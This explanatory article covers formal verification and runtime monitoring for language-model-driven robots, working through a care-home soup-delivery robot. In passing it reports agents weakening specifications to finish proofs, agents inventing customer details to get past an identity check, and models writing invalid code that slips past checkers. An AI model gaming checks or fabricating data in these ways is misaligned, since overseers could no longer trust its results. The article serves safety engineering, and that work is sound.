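Until recently, proofs about real software took experts years. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose roughly 8,700 lines of C have a machine-checked proof of correctness.

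Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team turned 239 of these tests into theorems. Each theorem establishes that the program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The project took a few weeks.

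Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof assistant with a small core program that checks every step, so nobody has to read the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

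The proofs cover only single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. They do not cover libraries loaded at run time or faulty hardware. They apply only to the chosen entry points, so a library may have bugs elsewhere, and Claude could not prove some targets. A program that returns the wrong answer without crashing can still satisfy the theorem.

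Other projects have proved more about what software does. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents helped to verify xv6, a small operating system, in 102 days. The proof has about 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of C and assembly, or about 240 lines of proof per line of code. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues had agents construct proofs for part of liblzma, a compression library, over 1,595 sessions, while people kept control of the models and specifications (*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, 2026).

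This division of work also makes sense for a care home. A soup program has a dozen lines, so the effort of proving something about it is no longer much of an obstacle. The navigation software behind `go_to` is far larger. A proof that it never crashes would be valuable, since a robot that freezes in the corridor is a tripping hazard, but the proof would not cover where the robot goes.

When a language model translates a program into a formal language, the proof covers only the translation, as with the plans that GPT-5 translated for NuSMV. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude to model Etcd's version of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent. Claude's specification was essentially the one in the original Raft paper and had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with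 the real program.

Proofs about compiled code avoid that gap and remove the need to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents such a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most PCs. Some software always remains outside the proof, though. For example, *who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) reports that fuzzing a verified compression program revealed a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language the program was written in.

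### What is different about robot code

A compression library takes in bytes and returns bytes, and a theorem can describe both completely. The soup program's inputs and outputs are physical, so even its numbers need units. `wait(1)` might mean one second or one millisecond, and a verifier that treats the argument as a plain number accepts both. In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one program supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds and another treated it as newton-seconds. An engineer can prevent such errors by defining separate types for seconds, metres and degrees, so that the compiler rejects code that mixes them, and by using the same units in the contracts.

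Robot programs also run alongside other programs. The detector processes images while the delivery program counts them, and `person_in` may return only the latest stored result. If the detector freezes just after a clear image, the delivery program can read that result twenty times and start the robot moving. The loop invariant still holds for the list of readings, but the readings no longer come from twenty different images. The contract for `person_in` must therefore guarantee a new image for each call. Proofs about single-threaded programs, like those from Anthropic and Theorem, do not cover such interactions. The xv6 proof covers concurrency, but only under a stated model of how processors share memory.

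The functions that move the robot usually come without a formal description, so an engineer has to write their contracts from the manual and from measurements, including what happens on failure. For example, `pick_up("soup")` may return normally even though the gripper has missed the bowl. If its contract guarantees that h is true, every later step of the proof assumes that the robot has the bowl, which may still be in the kitchen. A camera could check the grip, but Li and colleagues report that the best of thirteen detectors based on vision-language models had a balanced accuracy of only 0.77 when judging whether such manipulations had worked. Some functions are neural networks, whose contracts are even harder to justify.

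A home robot can avoid using model-written control code for movement, so there is none to verify. In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (Bayat, Abate and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes only the data of a problem: the boundaries, the start, the targets and the obstacles. A conventional tool called Dionysos divides the possible positions and headings into a grid. For each cell and each steering command, it computes every cell that the vehicle might reach, then searches for commands that take the vehicle to the target without touching an obstacle. The resulting controller is correct for the data it was given, but it can still steer the vehicle into a laundry trolley if the language model puts the trolley half a metre from its real position.

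A second language model compares the data with the original description and requests corrections, at most twice. Bayat and colleagues chose this low limit because, in longer exchanges, the first model sometimes produced incorrect code that looked valid enough to get past the checker.

### Factory controllers

The most direct evidence about control code written by language models comes from factories. Factory machines often run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which repeat a cycle of reading all their sensors and computing their outputs many times a second. This suits model checking because a model checker can treat each cycle as one step.

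LLM4PLC, published in 2024, placed a language model in a loop with a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker. This raised the share of programs that passed from 47% to 72%, according to *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that also runs each program and cancels all earlier results whenever the model edits the code. That rule is worth copying because even a small edit can invalidate a proof. The robot manufacturer KUKA uses the system in its development software, and internal projects reportedly took 45% less development time on average.

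Across seven language models, SemaPLC reached an average "verified-pass" rate of 72.6% on 117 tasks, compared with 63.9% for the best alternative. A program passes if it satisfies at least 80% of its required properties, so a program with five properties could pass while violating any one of them.

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests what such programs do to simulated equipment. One typical fault closely resembles the flaw in the soup program. A controller commands a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper is slow, though still within its permitted range, the lift goes up without the workpiece. The commands are in the right order, but the program never checks that the grip is complete.

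When asked directly for programs, GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy tasks but only 25% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. Kim and colleagues then adapted four generate-and-verify systems to use the same model. The table gives percentages for the hard tasks, and its violation columns count only programs that ran.

| Method | Motion tasks completed | Motion runs with a safety violation | Handling tasks completed | Handling runs with a safety violation |
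|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 22.9 | 73.3 | 28.7 | 34.4 |
| LLM4PLC | 0 | 43.8 | 23.8 | 48.4 |
| Agents4PLC | 0 | 79.2 | 16.4 | 27.9 |
| AutoPLC | 12.5 | 71.4 | 31.2 | 25.4 |
| SemaPLC | 12.5 | 85.4 | 9.8 | 39.3 |

None of the four systems was consistently better than the model alone. They may do better in their original form or with larger budgets, but the results give reason not to treat a pass inside such a loop as evidence of safe behaviour.

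A faulty program can pass its checks if the generated properties contain the same mistake. This happened with one program from Agents4PLC, which had to release a workpiece onto a receiver. The program waited for the receiver to confirm receipt before letting go, but the receiver could confirm only after the release. It passed its checks and then waited forever.

### Specifications too weak to matter

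A verifier can also accept a program because the specification demands almost nothing. This is valid Dafny:

```
method WaitUntilClear() returns (clear: int)
  ensures clear >= 0
{
  clear := 0;
}
```

The postcondition, written after `ensures`, requires only that the count is not negative. Dafny proves it immediately, even though the method never reads any camera data.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often this can happen. They rebuilt an existing system for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7, and ran it on a standard set of small programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, so "verified" meant very little for them. This was largely because the system's prompt expressed the requirements as test cases, which Dafny assumes to be true and does not prove. Only 1.9% of the accepted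 programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification, though some of the remaining 3.4% may also have had useful postconditions.

Vempaty and colleagues' own system rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. This check takes less than a hundredth of a second and would catch the method above. It cannot determine whether the specification is adequate, and 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests on two benchmarks.

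A precondition can also weaken a proof by excluding cases that matter. *VERINA* (2025) describes a model-written precondition that required a number k to be smaller than the count of distinct items in a list, although k could also equal that count. For the soup program, a precondition that nobody uses the corridor during a delivery would make a proof worthless, just as an environment model without people would.

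People make such mistakes too. When PLC engineers audited the 117 tasks used to test SemaPLC, they found faults in the reference checks for 43 of them. A language model may also change the specification to make a proof succeed. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. The home should therefore finalize the specification before the model starts, and let the model change only the code, the invariants and the proof.

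An engineer can then test the specification by deliberately introducing an error into the program. For example, if the engineer deletes line 8, the soup program no longer resets its count when somebody appears. If the verifier still accepts the program, the specification does not protect the residents.

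## Checking while the robot runs

Suppose an engineer has repaired the soup program and a model checker has verified it. The robot is waiting at the kitchen door with the soup while somebody walks down the corridor. A resident leans on the robot to steady herself, and it rolls through the door into the occupied corridor. The proof is still valid despite this, because in the environment model a waiting robot stays where it is.

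No environment model includes everything that can happen to a robot. Some robots also have no plan to check in advance, because a language model chooses one action at a time or a neural network produces the movements directly. In both cases the care home needs a runtime monitor, a program that checks the robot's behavior while it runs and reacts when the robot violates a specification or is about to. A monitor uses sensor readings, so it doesn't have to predict what people will do. However, it covers only the current run and may detect a problem too late to prevent it.

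### A monitor for the corridor clause

The automaton that found the fault in the soup plan can also serve as a monitor for the clause G((¬c ∧ p) → X ¬c). The model checker ran it on every trace that the model allowed. The monitor runs it on the single trace that the robot is producing, one state at a time. As before, the condition changes from "clear" to "warned" when the detector reports somebody while the robot is outside the corridor, and to "violated" if the robot is inside in the next state. This is how the monitor handles the delivery described above:

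| What happens | State | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is at the dock | { } | Clear | Inconclusive |
| It reaches the kitchen | {k} | Clear | Inconclusive |
| It picks up the soup as somebody enters the corridor | {k, h, p} | Warned | Inconclusive |
| It waits | {k, h, p} | Warned | Inconclusive |
| A resident leans on it | {c, h, p} | Violated | False |
| The person in the corridor leaves | {c, h} | Violated | False |

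The verdicts follow a definition in *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022). A monitor returns "true" if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the formula, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Here the verdict becomes "false" in the fifth state and stays "false", because nothing the robot does later can undo the violation. Even without a violation, the verdict could never become "true", because the robot might still break the rule at the next step.

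The monitor stores only one word however long the robot runs, so it needs very little computing power. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes a standard construction that turns an LTL formula into a finite machine with these three outputs, so engineers don't have to design one by hand.

### Why "eventually delivered" never becomes false

For the delivery, F(r ∧ h), the monitor returns "true" as soon as the robot is in room 4 with the soup. Until then the verdict is "inconclusive" and never "false", because however long the robot waits, some continuation still ends with a delivery. For the assumption that the corridor always becomes free again, G F ¬p, a monitor can never return "true" or "false", because any finite run can continue in a way that satisfies or violates it.

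In *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, Fischer (2025) proposes replacing the verdict for such formulas with a prediction and a confidence score. The prediction eventually becomes correct and its confidence then keeps growing, but the guarantee doesn't specify when this happens. A care home can more simply set a deadline. If w becomes true ten minutes after the nurse speaks, the monitor for ¬w U (r ∧ h) returns "true" if the soup arrives before then and "false" when the time runs out.

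Knowledge of the surroundings can also let a monitor reach a verdict earlier. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define a monitor relative to a model of the system and to what an observer can see of it. Suppose the model specifies that the kitchen made only one bowl of soup. If the robot drops it, no continuation within the model delivers the soup, so the monitor can immediately return "false" for F(r ∧ h). This verdict depends on the model being accurate, and would be wrong if the kitchen could make more soup.

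### What to do about a violation

The monitor in the table detected the violation after the robot had entered the corridor. To prevent violations, it has to intercept commands before they reach the motors. For instance, it can refuse the command "go to the corridor" whenever the condition is "warned". This would not have helped when the resident leaned on the robot. No command caused that movement, so the monitor could only respond to it.

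Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing down both the forbidden situation and the response. The corridor clause might look like this:

```
rule @occupied_corridor
trigger go_to
check
    into_corridor
    person_reported
enforce
    stop
end
```

The rule applies when the robot is about to carry out `go_to` and both conditions under `check` are true. The engineer can choose among four responses. `stop` ends the task, so the resident gets no soup. `user_inspection` asks a person whether to go ahead, which interrupts the nurse and lets her approve something dangerous. `invoke_action` substitutes an action chosen in advance, and the nurse would probably want "wait" here. `llm_self_examine` reports the violation to the language model and requests another action, which makes sense when the engineer can't foresee the best alternative.

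Wang and colleagues tested the system on a simulated household robot with ten categories of dangerous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop. The robot carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category without the rules and none with them. The rules reduced the share of safe tasks it completed only slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the same dataset, so the rules would probably be less effective in a home with risks the dataset does not cover. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules instead, one banned all pouring, even for watering a houseplant, and another did not cover the danger of heating a kettle full of wine.

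SafeGate, which screens instructions before the robot plans anything, also has a runtime part. Obi and colleagues compile the hazard templates that matched an instruction into a contract with three kinds of condition. For the soup, it might contain these:

| Condition | When the monitor checks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | After every action | Outside the kitchen, the soup is no hotter than 50 °C |
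| Guard | Before a particular action | Before "go to the corridor", the detector reports nobody there |
| Abort condition | Before and after every action | A person is within 30 cm of the bowl |

Any violation halts the robot, and the monitor then rejects every further action, so the language model cannot override the halt. One weakness is that the monitor checks nothing while an action is under way. Driving along a ten-metre corridor at 0.5 metres per second could be a single action, which would leave the robot unchecked for twenty seconds. The permanent halt is also a drawback in a corridor, because the robot can't move aside for somebody with a walking frame. Obi and colleagues tried the contracts on a physical robot but report only that they were useful, without any figures.

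### Telling the language model what went wrong

If a monitor only refuses an action, the language model may well propose it again, since nothing in its prompt has changed. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman et al., 2024) addresses this by explaining each refusal. A person writes the constraints in English, GPT-4 translates them into LTL, and an expert checks the formulas. The Safety Chip joins the formulas with "and" and converts the result to an automaton. When the planner proposes an action, the system works out which propositions the action would change and how the automaton would respond, and removes the action if it would violate a constraint. GPT-4 then uses the constraints and the proposition changes to write an explanation, and the system adds this explanation to the planner's prompt.

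In one example, an agent in a kitchen has to reach the toilet. It proposes walking to the bathroom and learns that it must enter the living room first. It then proposes the living room and learns that it must visit the bedroom before that. Its next plan is a valid route. The automaton alone determines whether an action is a violation, so a poor explanation delays the agent but does not allow a forbidden action.

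The researchers tested the system on 20 simulated household tasks with up to five constraints each, and on two tasks with up to ten constraints using a physical Spot robot. The table gives percentages for the robot and for the more realistic of two simulated experiments.

| Planner | Simulation: completed | Simulation: safe | Spot: completed | Spot: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without constraints | 94 | 30 | not tested | not tested |
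| GPT-4 with constraints in its prompt | 96 | 62 | 98 | 34 |
| Code as Policies | not tested | not tested | 53 | 55 |
| Safety Chip, formulas unchecked | 88 | 94 | not tested | not tested |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by an expert | 98 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

When the constraints were put in the prompt, 75% of runs on Spot were safe with fewer than five constraints, and none were safe with more than five. In three further tests, the constraints contradicted the task. The Safety Chip stopped without violating any constraints, while the other two planners continued with the task.

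The perfect scores depend on the expert, and they drop to 94% without one. Yang and colleagues also excluded mechanical failures and assumed that the system always has the right truth value for every proposition. But if the detector misses a person, the monitor will miss them too.

A monitor can also enforce rules that a language model learns from experience. *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) describes a system in which one model acts and a second model reads the completed runs and writes new LTL rules. Most of these rules prevent wasted effort. If the soup robot kept trying to pick up a bowl it was already holding, the second model might write G(h → X ¬pick_up). On 100 simulated household tasks, the rules raised the completion rate from 47% to 72%. The second model had up to two rounds to work on the tasks that had failed, so part of the gain may come from learning those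 particular tasks.

LogicGuard deletes a rule that blocks the planner too many times, in case the rule is too strict. This is sensible for a rule about wasted effort but dangerous for the corridor clause. If somebody stood talking in the corridor for fifteen minutes and the planner kept trying to enter, LogicGuard could delete the rule that protects that person. The home's standing requirements would have to be exempt from deletion.

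### Handing over to a simpler controller

Stopping is a reasonable response for a wheeled robot in an empty kitchen, but a drone that stops its motors falls. A robot arm that freezes while holding a hot pan leaves it hanging over whatever is below. Abrupt stops can cause accidents for ground vehicles too. o1 wrote a collision rule for AgentSpec's simulated car that made it brake suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the researchers' own rule adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking.

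The Simplex architecture switches the robot to a second controller instead of just stopping it. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has a high-performance controller that can't be fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The safe controller might make a drone hover and then land, or make the arm lower the pan onto the nearest heatproof surface.

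The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still succeed. Let R be the set of states from which the safe controller can keep the robot safe from then on. The method works like this:

1. The robot starts in a state in R.
2. At each check, the monitor computes every state that the complex controller could bring about before the next check.
3. If all of these states are in R, the complex controller stays in charge.
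4. Otherwise the safe controller takes over at once, while the robot is still in R.

The robot therefore never leaves R, whatever the complex controller does. The engineer has to verify the safe controller, the monitor and the model of the robot's motion, but can leave the complex controller unverified, even if it is a large neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the safe controller doesn't have to do everything the complex one can. The soup robot's safe controller, for example, only has to brake smoothly or, in the corridor, creep along the wall to the nearest exit.

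The guarantee still depends on step 2's model of how the robot will move, and a resident leaning on the robot can invalidate the prediction. If the engineer can certify only a small region R, the safe controller will interrupt often, even when there is no danger. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) enlarges the region by giving the monitor several safe controllers and computing, during the run, what each can achieve in the current situation. The system, designed for mobile robots that follow a path, stayed safe when the researchers injected faults. It also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

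### How early the monitor has to act

The monitor has to allow for the time the robot needs to react. Suppose the soup robot takes an image every 0.1 seconds, the detector needs 0.15 seconds to process it, and the brake command takes another 0.05 seconds to reach the motors. If a resident appears just after the robot has taken an image, up to 0.3 seconds pass before it starts to brake. At 0.5 metres per second it covers 0.15 metres in that time, and it needs another 0.2 metres to stop without spilling the soup:

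0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.35 metres

If the robot is less than 35 centimetres from the corridor when the resident appears, it will enter no matter what the monitor does. The home can shrink this zone by making the robot approach the door slowly. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 0.1 metres per second the robot travels 3 centimetres during the delay and 0.8 centimetres while braking, a total of less than 4 centimetres.

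The choice of checker affects the delay far more than the other parts do. AgentSpec took about a millisecond to evaluate a rule for the household robot. In that time, the soup robot would move half a millimetre at full speed. The fast screening model in LEASH would add up to 2 seconds to the delay, raising the stopping distance to as much as 1.35 metres. A general-purpose language model that adds 12 seconds would raise it to 6.35 metres. A language model can help choose the robot's next task, but it is too slow to be part of the path from the detector to the brakes.

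### What blocking costs

A monitor can block nearly every violation and still leave the robot unable to do its job. The most discouraging figures come from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested software agents that handle shop orders and flight bookings through database transactions. A verifier, the same language model with a different prompt, checked each proposed action and returned bad ones for revision. In one setting it caught 94% of the proposals that broke a rule, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and without a violation.

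The agents did no better without a verifier, when the share was between 0 and 2.6%, so blocking does not explain their poor performance. One reason for the low scores is that a single violation makes a whole task unsafe, however many others the verifier catches. The agents often invented customer details to get past an identity check. After nearly 85% of interventions, they failed to find a safe alternative. Dantas and colleagues give this finding their lowest rating for certainty because it comes from a single study. The study also used small models, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, and no robots.

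A better response to violations can considerably improve the result. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Agent-C on the same benchmark. Before an agent acts, an SMT solver checks whether the run so far, plus the new action, can still satisfy the specification. If it can't, Agent-C returns to an earlier point in the model's output and has the model generate a different, permitted action. Every run obeyed the specification. The table shows how many retail tasks a small model, Qwen3-8B, completed without breaking a rule.

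| Response to a forbidden action | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
| Reject it, using AgentSpec | 29.4% |
| Ask the model again, using Agent-C | 36.5% |
| Generate a permitted action, using Agent-C | 42.1% |

The unguarded agent scores badly partly because the measure excludes every task in which it broke a rule. The other three rows are a fairer comparison, and among them substitution does better than rejection. Agent-C also raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 76.5% to 80.5%, although there it could only ask the model for a new action because it can't control how a commercial model generates text.

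The results for robots vary widely. On Spot, the Safety Chip blocked every violation without reducing the completion rate, while AgentSpec lowered its simulated robot's completion rate by about four percentage points. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that uses 30 sample runs of each task to estimate how likely the robot is to reach an unsafe state, and intervenes before it does. Without the monitor, a simulated household robot broke a rule in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of its tasks. With the monitor set to prioritize safety, the robot completed only 10.4%. The first two figures add up to 100%, which suggests that the robot completed its task whenever it broke no rule. If so, the monitor stopped about five out of six runs that would have completed the task safely.

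At the other extreme, the monitors in *LabGuard* (2026) intervened at most 0.5% of the time on simulated laboratory robots and did not reduce the robots' success. In the main tests, however, the same monitors were used to record violations, so any they missed would not be counted. *RoboSafe* (2025) falls between the two extremes. It makes a household agent carry out a missing corrective step and then continue with its task. For the soup robot, that step might be closing the lid before leaving the kitchen.

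One drawback of a monitor that judges one action at a time is that it can let the robot reach a point where every available action breaks a rule. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety, but they note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task. Suppose the home also forbids the robot to stand in the corridor for more than a minute or to enter room 4 while a nurse is washing somebody. The robot enters an empty corridor, which every rule permits, and finds the nurse washing somebody in room 4. Meanwhile, somebody has parked a laundry trolley in front of the kitchen door. After a minute, the robot breaks a rule whether it stays in the corridor or enters room 4. A check of the whole plan could have found this problem before the robot set off, provided that the environment model included the trolley.

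## What cannot be proved about the learned parts

Even with a correct specification, a verified program and a runtime monitor, the care home's robot can still drive into a resident whom the detector misses. Engineers can read conventional software and reason about its rules, but nobody has written down the rules a learned part follows, because it gets its behaviour from training examples. The soup robot has three such parts: the language model that plans, the detector that sets p to true or false, and a vision-language-action model that moves the arm to pick up the bowl.

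| Learned part | What a check outside it can guarantee | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | No plan runs unless it satisfies the specification in the environment model | That the plan does what the nurse wanted, or that the model finds a plan at all |
| Person detector | The robot responds correctly to every report | That the report is true |
| Model that moves the arm | The arm stays within limits on speed, force and space | That it grips the bowl and doesn't spill the soup |

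The language model is the easiest of the three learned parts to deal with, because another program can check its plan before the robot moves. The check works the same way whatever led the model to write a dangerous plan, even if somebody planted a hidden trigger during training.

A proof about the language model itself would be far harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible instructions of ten tokens, and a verifier that can only query the model may have to try all of them. A proof is more likely to be feasible if the inputs fit a compact formal description, such as a fixed grammar of commands. But there is little need for such a proof in a home where every plan is checked.

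### One wrong entry in 25 days

Nothing outside the detector can correct its reports in the same way. The following figures are invented. Suppose that the robot arrives at the corridor 20 times a day, that somebody is there on 10% of those occasions, and that the detector misses the person on 2% of the occasions when somebody is there. The 2% applies to the whole decision to enter, not to a single image. The expected number of wrong entries per day is

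20 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.04

The robot therefore enters an occupied corridor about once every 25 days, and has about a 70% chance of doing so at least once in a month. Every such entry violates the requirement, though not every one injures somebody, since the resident may step aside or the detector may find her a moment later.

The proof is still valid because it is about p, whether the detector reports a person, but the requirement is about q, whether a person is really there. The two are connected only by the detection assumption G(q → p), which fails on 2% of the occasions when a person is there.

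If the home will tolerate one wrong entry in ten years, the detector may miss a person on only one in 7,300 of those occasions, or about 0.014%. After *n* independent trials without a miss, an engineer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*, so confirming this rate would take about 21,900 trials with a person in the corridor and no misses. At two such occasions a day, the trials would take 30 years. Staged trials would be quicker, but the result would depend on how closely the actors resemble the residents.

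### What a verifier can prove about a network

A test covers only the images in it. Neural network verification aims to prove something about every input in a given range. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe local robustness as the most widely studied property. The engineer starts with an image x₀ whose correct label is c and chooses a small number ε. The verifier then tries to prove that the network gives the label c to every image x with

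|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

A successful proof shows that changing each pixel by at most ε cannot change the network's answer. For a network that outputs a number, such as a distance, the proof instead limits how much that number can change when the input changes by a limited amount.

Verifiers usually compute bounds layer by layer. An example adapted from Vorobyov and Ilyushin has two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes a + b and a − b, and the second adds the results, so the output is always 2a. Suppose the verifier must prove that the output never exceeds 3.

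1. Both a + b and a − b lie between −2 and 2.
2. Adding these two ranges gives −4 to 4. The verifier can't confirm the limit, because it has treated the two results as independent although they share the same inputs.
3. It then splits each input's range at zero and repeats the calculation for the four combinations. If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, then a + b is at most 2 and a − b is at most 1, so the output is at most 3. The other three combinations also stay within the limit, which completes the proof.

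A verifier that stops after the second step is fast but may return "unknown" for a property that is true. If it keeps splitting, it will eventually prove or disprove the property, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows its results on six groups of problems.

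| What the networks do | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classify photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classify indoor objects when the camera moves | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Detect objects in images of 52 × 52 pixels | not clearly stated | 66 | 0 | 6 |
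| Classify images (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognize traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Some of the 18 VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, so that result is easy to overrate. The difficulty of verification also depends on the type of network, not just its size. Transformers, the type behind today's language models, are much harder to verify, so the α,β-CROWN team used only two or three layers in the vision transformer problems it proposed. Memory is another obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin nearly halved the memory needed per graphics processor by dividing the work between two, but for deeper networks the bounds became too loose to be useful. A second method kept the bounds exact but reduced peak memory by only 34% to 39%.

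The row on indoor objects comes closest to the soup robot's situation. Its proofs cover camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. At 0.5 metres per second, the soup robot travels that far in 20 microseconds, and it travels 5,000 times as far between images.

The verifiers also make mistakes. In the main track, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check, as proof assistants such as Rocq already do for software.

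### No formula for a person

Even a perfect verifier could not prove that the detector finds people. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that a verifier needs a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs. The verifier then tries to prove that no input in the first set leads to an output in the second. For the person detector, the unsafe output is "nobody there". The set of inputs would have to contain every possible image of the corridor with a person in it. Nobody knows how to define that set in terms of pixel values, which is why engineers train a network on examples instead.

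Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from one image that a person has labelled. The proof covers tiny variations of that image, but not an image of the same resident in a different coat. The proof can also hold when the detector is wrong. If the detector misses the woman behind the laundry trolley, a verifier may be able to prove that it also misses her in every slightly altered version of the image.

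The aircraft networks in the first row of the table do not have this difficulty. Their five inputs are physical quantities describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, so an engineer can state a real requirement as a formula over them. Three verifiers settled all 186 problems. The care home could use the same method for a small network that chooses how hard to brake from the measured speed and distance.

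Some researchers try to verify networks that take images as input by adding a second network that generates the images. In one of the competition's benchmarks, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the scenery, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The network under test then has to estimate the distance. The verifier can search a range of five numbers instead of thousands of pixels, and the requirement can be defined formally, as an estimate close to the distance given to the generator. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the benchmark's 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. But such a proof covers only the pictures that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover a vehicle half hidden by fog if the generator never draws one.

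### Contracts on perception error

Learned components come without specifications, but an engineer can write down how wrong they may be in a perception contract, which *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains. The contract must allow every error that the component actually makes in some range of surroundings, and the rest of the system must stay safe under every error the contract allows.

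Suppose the soup robot has to keep at least a metre away from people. Its camera software estimates the distance to the nearest person, and the contract limits the error to 0.3 metres. If the robot stops whenever the estimate is 1.3 metres or less, the true distance is more than a metre while it is moving. A full proof would add the braking distance. An engineer can also start with the space available, calculate the largest error the robot can tolerate, and test the camera against that figure.

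Researchers have used such contracts to prove that a simulated car stays in its lane. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) uses them to analyse automated landings. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) reverse the direction. Their contract takes an estimate and returns a set of values that contains the true one with high probability. A small drone landed safely on its pad with this contract but not without it.

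Contracts suit quantities such as distance better than they suit detection. If the detector misses a person, the robot has no estimate whose error a contract could bound. A contract for p would have to require that the detector reports everyone, which restates the detection assumption. Engineers also build these contracts from data collected under particular conditions. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) found no earlier work that gave guarantees for when those conditions change.

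### Model checking with measured error rates

If errors are unavoidable, an engineer can measure how often they occur and calculate what they do to the whole system. The best-known example is TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. It estimates from a camera image how far the plane is from the centre line and in which direction it is pointing. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed the system without looking inside the network:

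1. They divided the plane's possible positions into five classes and its headings into three.
2. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted its answers for each true class. When the plane was pointing straight ahead, the network recognized this 67.5% of the time. It reported a turn to one side 30.4% of the time and to the other side 2.1% of the time.
3. They replaced the camera and the network with a random choice that has these probabilities.
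4. They combined this random choice with models of the controller and of the plane's movement. The model checker PRISM then calculated the probability that the plane would leave the taxiway or turn too far within a given number of steps.

The size of the random model depends only on the number of classes, so the method would work equally well for a network with billions of parameters. The researchers also tested a guard that checks the network's internal activity for patterns that tend to accompany errors. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and after too many rejections it stops. About 82% of the images passed, and on those the network's accuracy for heading rose from 70% to 76%. The guard also lowered the calculated probability of an accident.

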